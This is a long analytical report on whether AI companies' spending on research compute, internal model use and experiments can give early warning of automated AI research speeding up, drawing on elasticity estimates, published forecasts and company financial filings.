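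They estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and researchers in two ways. The baseline uses the raw amount of research compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The other version counts near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by the compute that the company uses to train its models, on the theory that ideas for larger models need larger tests. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the margin of error includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

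Both versions start from the fact that wages took a shrinking share of what companies spent on researchers and compute. The price of computation fell dramatically relative to wages, so if companies still spent a growing share of the budget on it, they must have been using it in place of people. But training runs grew so fast that the cost of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies were spending a growing share on something that had become relatively more expensive, so they must have found it hard to replace. Whether the rise in compute's share shows that compute was replacing researchers therefore depends on whether the relevant price is that of an operation or an experiment.

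Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. They had better data for the baseline, but controlling for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline were correct.

The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem because the paper has no record of research compute over time. It instead sets research compute at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and the paper warns that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. It also means that the paper uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, which probably pushes the estimated elasticity toward zero.

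The baseline estimate is fragile too. It drops to 0.89 under a different measure of compute prices. With only the data since 2020, it is 1.49, with an uncertainty range that includes one. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but the predicted movement of the share changes direction at one. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

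### How tight the compute bottleneck is

If labor and experiments are complements, a fixed supply of chips limits the pace of progress, however many AI researchers a company runs. Whitfill and Wu show that a software intelligence explosion would then require each discovery to make further discoveries easier to find. But if that were true, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

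Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limit on speed for different degrees of substitution between labor and compute, assuming that the two matter equally today. The table converts the note's figures into elasticities and adds how a tenfold fall in the price of research labor would change spending.

| Elasticity between labor and experiments | Maximum speed of software progress, relative to today | Spending on labor relative to experiments, after labor becomes ten times cheaper |
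|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 32% of its old value |
| 0.67 | 4 times | 46% |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 68% |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 81% |
| 1 | No limit | Unchanged |

A small difference in elasticity greatly changes the maximum speed but only modestly changes spending, so spending data would have to be very precise to distinguish a limit of 32 times today's pace from one of 1,024 times.

Epoch AI used an estimate of about 0.7 from US manufacturing to argue for a tight bottleneck, which would limit progress to about six times its present speed. Some AI researchers share the concern. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times faster than a person. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still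 be a bottleneck.

Forethought doubts that the manufacturing figure applies. Such estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganize around whichever input is plentiful. Automated researchers might reorganize in days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, design better ones and stop unpromising ones early.

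Forethought concludes from this that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It reaches that range partly by judging which speed limits are plausible, so the range isn't independent evidence that the limit is high.

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company with the same total compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much slower progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much faster progress. Otherwise, today's amount of research labor would have to be, by coincidence, the point at which more labor stops helping. This is a good argument against a very tight compute bottleneck, but it doesn't show how much faster progress would get.

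### Whether experiments must grow with frontier models

Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company that doubles its algorithms' efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The case for a bottleneck is much weaker if those experiments are good enough to test ideas for frontier models, but much stronger if such ideas need tests close to frontier size.

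The online discussion of *Slow corporations* centered on whether compute or labor is a tight bottleneck in AI research. The compute available for this research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the influential image-recognition system AlexNet appeared, and 2025. One side took this as evidence that neither is a tight bottleneck, because research kept advancing throughout. The other replied that the number of near-frontier experiments had not grown, and that extra compute might well have stopped helping if researchers had never been able to run anything larger than AlexNet.

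Forethought answers that algorithmic progress didn't slow over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments shrank because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have offset a shortage of experiments. A leading company could also have kept running the same number of large experiments while the rest of the world could run fewer.

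Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms improve faster at large scale, by 2.5-fold a year in pretraining compared with 1.5-fold at small scale, which suggests that small experiments miss part of the progress. Cunningham and colleagues think it is unclear whether the need for experiment compute grows with training compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Few organizations could run this test at full scale, because it needs enough compute for a frontier training run.

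AI progress could accelerate without any change in the internal inference share. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* points out that the elasticity between AI researchers and experiments describes how they combine at one moment, while an explosion depends on whether accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive over time. Suppose a better algorithm makes both AI researchers and experiments twice as productive. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity, and because the relative price of the two doesn't change, a company has no reason to move money from one to the other.

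Waiting time can also slow research without affecting the share. Ho and Whitfill note that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come in sequence.

A bottleneck could limit an acceleration without preventing it. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years of progress into that time.

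### What each view predicts for the share

The table sets out what each view implies for the internal inference share, before AI progress speeds up and while it is speeding up.

| View | Before an acceleration | During an acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| AI labor easily replaces both people and experiments | Rises as AI takes over from staff | Keeps rising as money also moves out of experiments |
| AI labor replaces people, but near-frontier experiments are a bottleneck | Rises as AI takes over from staff | Falls as AI labor gets cheaper and money moves to experiments |
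| Better algorithms make AI labor and experiments cheaper at the same rate | Rises as AI takes over from staff | Levels off once few salaries are left to replace |
| AI and people are complements, and some tasks still need people | Rises if AI mainly gains new tasks, falls if it mainly gets cheaper | Depends on the same two forces, and falls if AI stops gaining tasks |

An early rise fits every view, so it is a sign of automation but poor evidence that an acceleration will follow. A later fall is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the company has stopped automating its research or that AI labor has become so plentiful that money is better spent on experiments. Figures for the amount of AI labor would help distinguish these cases, because in the second the amount should keep growing even as its share of spending falls.

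The randomized trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose could also show which view is right, especially the cheaper version they suggest, which uses AI labor instead of human labor. That version would measure how well AI labor can make up for scarce experiments. The data from 2014 to 2024 can't show this because they describe human researchers.

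## Forecasts of where an automated developer would put its compute

Forecasters disagree about whether an AI company that automated its research would take computing power away from its customers. In the most detailed forecast, the company does so on a large scale, but critics of that forecast expect most AI systems to do ordinary work for customers throughout. Forecasters can show that spending would give warning of an acceleration only if they calculate how the company would divide its compute. If they assume a shift toward research, their forecast shows only what that shift would look like.

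### A company that keeps its compute for itself

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company automates its own AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates what share of its compute such a company would give to each use, basing the early years on OpenAI.

| Share of the company's compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
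|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Customers' share of compute falls by more than half because the company delays releasing its best models once they make its own researchers much more productive. Customers still get far more compute than before, since the company's total grows sixtyfold over the period.

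Experiments gain the most. Dean reasons that once AI supplies plenty of research labor, compute for testing ideas becomes scarce. He therefore never gives AI researchers more than 6% of the compute, since a larger share would leave them too little for experiments. In the terms of the previous section, he assumes that labor and experiments are complements.

That constant 6% provides much more labor at the end of 2027 than at the start, because the company's total compute doubles and its best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 2 trillion. The company therefore runs 600,000 copies instead of 300,000, each almost twice as fast.

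Dean doesn't calculate the spending measures defined earlier, but versions of three of them can be calculated from his figures. Research compute here means all compute except what is used for monitoring and for serving customers.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute as a share of all compute | 65% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 83% |
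| Internal inference as a share of research compute | 1.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% | 7.2% |
| Internal-to-external inference ratio | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

In the scenario, AI multiplies the pace of AI research by 4 in the first quarter of 2027 and by 2,000 in the last. The share of compute used for internal inference rises fivefold between 2024 and early 2027, but then falls slightly, from 7.8% to 7.2%, as research accelerates during 2027. The ratio of internal to external inference keeps rising through 2027, but only because customers get a smaller share of compute.

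None of this is evidence that a real company would spend this way. Dean derived the total compute from evidence about chip factories, memory supply and companies' investment plans, but he calls his division of that total "a best guess not an informed forecast". The shares for 2027 are his judgment of what a company would want in a scenario where AI takes over its research that year.

The delay in releasing models is especially open to dispute. In *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, Tom Davidson says companies might start keeping their best models private once those models drive most of their research. The researchers interviewed for the article thought companies weren't yet hiding much better models, because their valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical edge. If competition kept customers' share of compute at 30%, the internal-to-external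 ratio in late 2027 would be 0.20 instead of 0.46, even with the same amount of AI research inside the company.

### Faster research without a change in the share

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the models behind *AI 2027*. Under the forecasters' median assumptions, it predicts superhuman AI coders in 2032 instead of 2027 or 2028, mainly because it gives a lower estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated.

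In the new model, better coding helps less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments. Further acceleration depends mostly on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. In the fastest simulations, improvements in taste are usually enough on their own to make each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. Such a company could go through an intelligence explosion without reallocating any compute, because its AI researchers would get more out of each experiment.

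Like Dean's forecast, the model assumes a division of compute between experiments and AI labor rather than calculating the best one. Moving a chip from one use to the other might therefore raise the model's research output. If so, the cost-minimizing argument that Cunningham and colleagues use to interpret spending shares wouldn't apply to the model.

Both forecasts draw partly on Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model, which treated compute as the main driver of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the model started with an estimate, based on the human brain, of how much training compute an AI would need to match people. It split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20% of the tasks to all of them. Research progress then depended on the share of tasks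 automated and the compute for experiments and for running AI workers.

In Davidson's model, extra compute for AI workers achieves little until training has made them able to do more of the tasks, so a rise in spending on them would be a response to better AI models. With his original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the median prediction is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

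*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the whole economy, simulates how compute is divided between training and inference, along with investment and economic growth. It is therefore more likely than Dean's table to show when spending would shift. But its inference category includes serving customers, so a rise in inference's share wouldn't show whether AI was doing more research or more other work.

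At the other extreme, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse hold the shares constant in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that total AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could do the same work, would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends continued until AI matched human research labor. The compute needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, and the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold, which together give the 25-fold growth.

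The 2.5-fold figure depends partly on how companies divide compute between training and inference. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a roughly even split from Ege Erdil's work on the best allocation. A company can train a model longer so that it needs less compute to run, or train it less and let it use more compute on each problem. If 1% more compute for either one always saves 1% of the compute for the other, a company that spends $6 billion on inference and $4 billion on training can save about $60 million of inference by adding $40 million of training. Total spending is lowest when the two amounts are equal.

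Erdil's even split therefore follows if the trade-off is about one for one. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the split stays the same as inference grows. They also assume that research keeps a roughly constant fraction of all inference, so their forecast can't show whether that fraction would rise before an acceleration. It does suggest that the fraction might not matter much. If that fraction doubled in one year, AI research effort would grow 50-fold instead of 25-fold, but most of the growth would still come from more efficient models and more chips.

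### The case that most compute will serve customers

In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that companies will mostly use AI for work unrelated to research, even after AI can do research as well as people. They start with the sources of past economic growth. US labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private and public research each contributed roughly 0.2 percentage points, together about a fifth of the growth.

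Most of the value of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so companies have less incentive to use AI for research. The US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would produce the most value by automating the work the economy spends the most on, which is mainly ordinary work.

They also doubt that AI will master research first. They reviewed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that AI could do only 6 by abstract reasoning alone. The others involve physical skills, coordination with people or long projects. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a researcher's job, it will be able to do most other jobs too. In AI research, they expect a shortage of compute for experiments to stop a software explosion early (see the previous section).

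The growth figures come from data, but they describe the average return to research across the economy, and an AI developer is an unusual company. OpenAI already spent more of its compute on research than on customers in 2024, and a developer can profit from its own discoveries by releasing a better model before its rivals do. The evidence about medical scientists also applies poorly to AI research, which is mostly done on computers.

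Erdil and Barnett's forecast also covers the whole economy, so it conflicts with *AI 2027* less than it seems to. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute in late 2027 and gives 6% of that to AI researchers, or about 1% of the world total. Most of the world's AI systems could be working for customers while a few developers put nearly all of their own compute into research. The main difference between the forecasts is how much that research would achieve. Epoch AI published the broad-automation forecast as a description of gradual change that everyone would notice, whereas in *AI 2027* the largest changes start inside one company.

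If Erdil and Barnett are right about developers as well, sales should grow faster than research, and the research share of total spending should fall. A long rise in that share at the leading developers would be evidence against their view. A fall wouldn't prove them right, because rapid sales growth can lower the share even while research is being automated.

Barnett made a related argument for Epoch AI in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. Barnett expected such efficiency to raise spending on chips, while some commentators expected it to reduce spending. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. It also makes AI cheaper to use, which raises total spending if AI can easily replace other things businesses buy, especially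 labor.

Barnett points out that spending on AI compute grew more than a thousandfold during a decade in which algorithms improved rapidly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, but they may not have caused this increase, because investors were also becoming more optimistic about AI. Barnett also gives a counterexample. Computers' share of the US economy rose to about 1% by 2000 as they got cheaper, then declined as the market became saturated. He expects AI to avoid that pattern only if it can replace human workers on a large scale. Businesses might then spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, which would raise compute spending from about 0.6% of the economy to 60%.

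Barnett's argument is about total spending, not how a developer would divide it. Larger training runs would raise the share that goes to research, while cheaper AI services would lower it by bringing in more customers. If businesses started paying for AI instead of wages, most of the new compute would probably go to serving them, and the research share could fall even as the economy grew faster than ever before.

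### How the forecasts have fared so far

Outsiders can check only the early years of these forecasts, and only in a few categories. Dean's estimate of total compute has been fairly accurate so far. He expected the leading company to use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents (the processing power of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips) in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.7 million a year later. The midpoint of those two figures is just over 1 million.

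His spending figures are harder to judge because he gives two sets. His table of compute use has the company spending $12.5 billion in 2025 and $30 billion in 2026, while his financial projections have $16 billion and $40 billion. OpenAI actually spent $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026.

The share of compute that serves customers has risen, although Dean forecast that it would fall. His figure of 33% for 2024 was close to the 31% implied by the press reports that Epoch AI collected, and he expected 30% in 2025. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference that year, though its separate analysis of the company's profits used 40% for inference. Anthropic also gave customers about 40% in 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures of $4.1 billion for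 research compute and $2.7 billion for inference.

This is only weak evidence against the forecast for 2027, because Dean expected little change before the company automated its research. Progress has also been slower than in the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, although compute had grown mostly on schedule. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the group estimated that the rapid acceleration it had predicted for 2027 would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. By mid-2026 it had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. A company following the scenario at this slower pace wouldn't yet have made the large shift of compute away from customers.

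OpenAI's roughly even division of compute in 2025 resembles the split that MacAskill and Moorhouse used but doesn't confirm it, because the categories differ. Their split is between training and inference, while the OpenAI figure counts experiments together with training. Dean's figures for AI researchers, 3% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, can't be tested because developers don't publish that share.

The forecast's starting point for experiments is probably too low. Dean gave them 4% of all compute in 2024 and gave training runs 40%. But Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute that year went to research and experiments. Some of the gap may be because Dean's training runs include attempts that Epoch AI counts as experiments. The 40% also doesn't match the training runs he describes, in which 100,000 chips train one model for four months and the equivalent of 100,000 chips do reinforcement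 learning for two and a half months. Those runs would use about 22% of a year's chip time at a company with 250,000 chips.

This matters because the rise in experiments' share of compute, from 4% to 35%, is the largest shift in his forecast and the one that continues while progress is accelerating. If experiments already took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, they used about a third of all its compute before AI had automated much research. A real company that followed the rest of the scenario might then barely increase the share of compute it gives to experiments.

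## What company accounts show

Published accounts and press reports cover only a few AI developers and at most two or three years. Their figures for how much those companies spend on compute are fairly good, but their figures for the share that goes to research are much less reliable.

### Research compute at four developers

The earliest usable figures for a leading developer are OpenAI's from 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year. About $500 million of this, or a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

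Ho and Whitfill's figure of 59% for compute's share of OpenAI's research spending excludes training runs. Including them raises the share to 88%, based on $5 billion of compute and the same salaries.

Epoch AI compiled similar figures for three other companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports of a projected $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue, with $4.1 billion spent on training. The reported gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost about 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

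| Millions of dollars (share of expenses) | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including everything else | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
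| Everything else | Included in staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |

The research percentages leave out spending on research staff, so the full research share of total spending is higher. If every employee did research, that share would be 61% at MiniMax and 82% at Z.ai.

Z.ai has the highest share of expenses going to research compute, although its models are behind the frontier. An alarm set at 50% of expenses would have gone off for Z.ai but not for Anthropic, which had far more compute and better models. Nearly all of the gap comes from the compute used to serve customers, which was only 3% of Z.ai's expenses because it had so few customers. When that compute is excluded, research compute is 59% of the remaining expenses at Anthropic and 60% at Z.ai.

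Denain and Wu reason that a company that is catching up can learn from the leaders which ideas work, skip many experiments, and use more of its research compute for final training runs. MiniMax, which used 23% for final runs, fits this account. Anthropic has also accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai used 12% for final runs, which is closer to OpenAI's share.

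The evidence on final runs is limited, though. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure drops to about 12%.

Even audited accounts leave some uncertainty about research compute. Z.ai's figure includes compute services it bought from other companies but not hardware it owned, so 59% is probably a little low. For MiniMax, Epoch AI's table lists $142 million over three quarters, while Denain and Wu give $141 million over four. The two figures presumably cover slightly different items.

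### The longest series available

OpenAI's series covers only two years. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent roughly $7 billion on compute in 2024, about 69% of it for research, and $16.3 billion in 2025, between 50% and 60% of it for research. Spending on research compute therefore grew from about $5 billion to between $8 billion and $10 billion, while its share of all compute spending fell.

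No comparable split exists yet for 2026. Even if only 30% of the $50 billion planned for that year went to research, research spending would be $15 billion, at least 50% more than in 2025.

Anthropic's figures are more detailed. In October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company must file with US regulators before selling shares to the public, and on November 2 it added third-quarter results. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the filing, gives compute costs per dollar of revenue for the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The filing also reports compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by compute costs. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives this as 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025. Figures for two more quarters can be worked out by subtraction from the half-year totals in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and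 Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $2.51 |
| Second, 2025 | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $1.77 |
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | At least $1.7 billion | At least $1.25 |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.1 billion | $3.0 billion | $1.45 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
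| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | At least $8.3 billion | At least $0.49 |

The third-quarter compute figures are minimums. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that compute made up more than half of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in expenses over the first nine months of 2026, and that third-quarter compute spending rose 382% from a year earlier.

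Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 adds up to about $7 billion, close to the $6.8 billion Epoch AI estimated for research and serving customers combined. This suggests that the compute line in Anthropic's accounts covers both, and that Epoch AI's compute figures were about right.

Epoch AI's total for expenses was too low. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Its revenue was $4.6 billion, so its expenses were at least $12.6 billion, and research compute was at most 33% of them instead of 42%. Part of the difference probably arises because the press reported a kind of loss that excludes depreciation and often excludes pay in stock. The nine-point gap between the two estimates is about as large as many of the changes an observer would hope to detect.

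Compute fell from 72% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first half of 2025 to 53% in the first half of 2026. Research compute is part of total compute, so it was at most 53% of expenses in the later period.

This drop came while Anthropic was trying to automate its research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. In the November version, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anyone watching compute as a share of expenses would have seen it fall by 19 percentage points in the year before that warning.

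### How sales growth moves the research share

Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's expenses, 42% of which went to research compute, gives a realistic starting point for calculating how quickly sales can change that share. Suppose that over the following year, spending doubles to $8.2 billion on research compute and to $5.8 billion on staff and everything else. Suppose also that internal inference rises from 5% to 20% of research compute, so spending on AI labor grows eightfold. The table shows research compute's share of expenses for different rates of sales growth and two costs of serving customers.

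| Revenue after one year | If serving customers costs 60 cents per dollar of revenue | If it costs 15 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49% | 56% |
| 3 times as high | 37% | 51% |
| 5 times as high | 30% | 47% |
| 10 times as high | 20% | 40% |

Automation advances equally fast in every row. If revenue grows tenfold and costs stay at 60 cents, the share falls by more than half. Research compute would then have to grow nearly sixfold to keep the share at 42%.

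Growth of this size does happen. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. OpenAI's research compute at most doubled between 2024 and 2025. At these rates, the research share of total spending is nearly useless as a warning.

The cost of serving customers, per dollar of revenue, matters as much as sales growth, and at Anthropic it has changed a lot. At 60 cents per dollar, serving customers would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the cost per dollar must have fallen, through higher prices, cheaper chips or more efficient models.

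Whether research's share of expenses rose or fell depends on how far the cost of serving customers fell per dollar of revenue. In *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, Palazzolo takes an 85% margin from the filing. If this means serving customers cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, about $6.5 billion of compute was left for research in the first half of 2026, or 38% of all expenses. That would be a higher share than in 2025, despite much higher sales. But companies can calculate margins in several ways, for example by leaving out free users or counting only some products. If serving customers cost 30 cents per dollar of revenue, research compute would be 24% of expenses, and at 45 cents it would be less than 10%.

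Anthropic's accounts are therefore consistent with either a rise or a steep fall in the research share. A company could settle the question by also reporting how much compute it uses to serve customers, including those who don't pay.

### Chip prices, contracts and large training runs

The price of compute affects research compute's share of expenses even when a company does the same work. Todd reports that the price of renting compute had been falling by about 30% a year, then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If Anthropic had paid 30% more for all its compute in 2025, research compute would have gone from 42% to 45% of Epoch AI's total for the company's expenses. If it had paid 30% less, the share would have been 37%. A price change would have a smaller effect at first, because many contracts fix the price in advance.

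A rise in chip prices could be a sign that AI labor is becoming more valuable. Todd estimates that an Nvidia H100 chip, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. If AI systems could replace office workers who earn $50 an hour, companies would be willing to pay much more for the chips. But Todd also suggests that the increase could be a temporary effect of demand for Anthropic's coding tools. Developers' accounts would show higher compute costs in either case.

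Compute spending also depends on contract terms. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company blamed the resulting loss mainly on compute rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. It spent $5.0 billion on this short-term compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic didn't give the price difference, but if short-term compute cost 50% more, the company paid about $1.7 billion extra for the same amount of computing power. The higher price would raise the research share if Anthropic rented the chips for experiments and lower it if the chips served customers.

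Expenses unrelated to compute can change research compute's share of the total. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2.0 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. If it spent $6.2 billion on research compute that quarter, that would be 40% of expenses without the donation charge and 35% with it. Nolan's figures also imply about $1 billion of stock pay. The accounting cost of such pay can rise with a company's valuation, which makes staff look more expensive relative to compute.

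Long contracts commit a company to paying for chips before it knows what it will do with them. Anthropic had signed agreements worth about $895 billion by the time of its November filing. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027, compared with at least $33 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of compute spending. Commitments like these are among the few figures that show outsiders growth in compute well before it reaches the accounts, but they don't show how much of the compute is for research.

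Compute commitments that can't be cancelled can also cause a false alarm. Tully finds that Anthropic can't cancel about 70%, by value, of the $630 billion in deals listed in its October filing. A company might commit to $40 billion of compute for a year, planning to use half for customers and half for research. If customer demand is a quarter lower than expected, $5 billion of compute becomes free, and managers might give it to researchers. Research's share of compute would then rise from 50% to 62.5% because sales were disappointing.

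Accounts show the timing of research less clearly when a company owns its chips. Anthropic has mostly rented compute from cloud providers, but Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes a plan to lease equipment for its own data centers and, in some cases, buy the chips. A company normally records the cost of renting a chip for a month in that month, but spreads the cost of buying one over several years. If a company bought $10 billion of chips and spread the cost over five years, its accounts would show $2 billion a year, even if nearly all the research took place in the first year. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, so this has hardly affected its accounts so far.

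A single large training run can also raise the research share, though an ordinary one has little effect. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 had cost five times as much, its research compute would have risen from $5 billion to $7 billion, and from 69% to 76% of all compute. At MiniMax, where final runs are a larger part of the total, the same change would have raised research compute from 45% to 61% of expenses, above Z.ai's share.

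Anthropic may have made an increase on that scale in early 2026. Its Mythos model cost customers about five times as much as the previous model, which Todd takes as some evidence that Mythos was about five times larger. He thinks the two most plausible explanations for Mythos's strong results are an unusually large increase in training compute and chance.

A company that makes its training run five times larger can create a false warning. It pays for the run first, and a much better model comes out a few months later. From outside, it would look as though rising self-improvement spending had predicted an acceleration, even if AI had done none of the research. Observers can tell the difference by waiting for the next few models to see whether the acceleration continues, since a company can't keep increasing its training runs fivefold every few months.

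### AI labor and experiments on the same bill

None of these accounts separates the cost of AI systems that do research from the cost of the experiments they work on. When an agent writes training code, starts an experiment and reads the results, the company pays for chip time at every step. Outside businesses pay the developer to use the same agent, which adds to revenue, but use by the developer's own researchers brings in no payment and is counted only in the total compute bill.

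More detailed financial reports might not help much with measuring AI labor. Denain and Wu could separate final training runs from the rest because developers release the resulting models, and outsiders can estimate what it took to train them. AI labor doesn't result in a public product that outsiders could use in the same way. To measure it, a company has to label its computing jobs or count how much its researchers use its models. Some developers have begun to do the latter by tracking spending on AI agents per researcher.

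Suppose Anthropic had $6.5 billion of research compute in the first half of 2026. Internal inference would have cost about $0.3 billion if AI agents used 5% of that compute, and about $2 billion if they used 30%. Anthropic's published accounts would be identical in both cases.

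## What internal usage records show

OpenAI has published detailed figures on how much its own researchers use its models. One closely matches the internal inference share, with research compute as the denominator, but OpenAI reported the figure's growth without giving its level.

### A hundredfold rise from an unknown base

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the July launch post for a new family of models, reported that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It almost certainly started well below 1%, because training and experiments also use research compute. If those still took at least half of the compute in July, the starting share was at most 0.5%.

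The multiple doesn't give the July level, which could be almost anything.

| Share in January 2026 | Share in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 50% |

OpenAI would have had a very weak feedback loop with a share of 1%, whereas a share of 50% would have been close to the 51% that Cunningham and colleagues' condition implies when gamma is 0.3.

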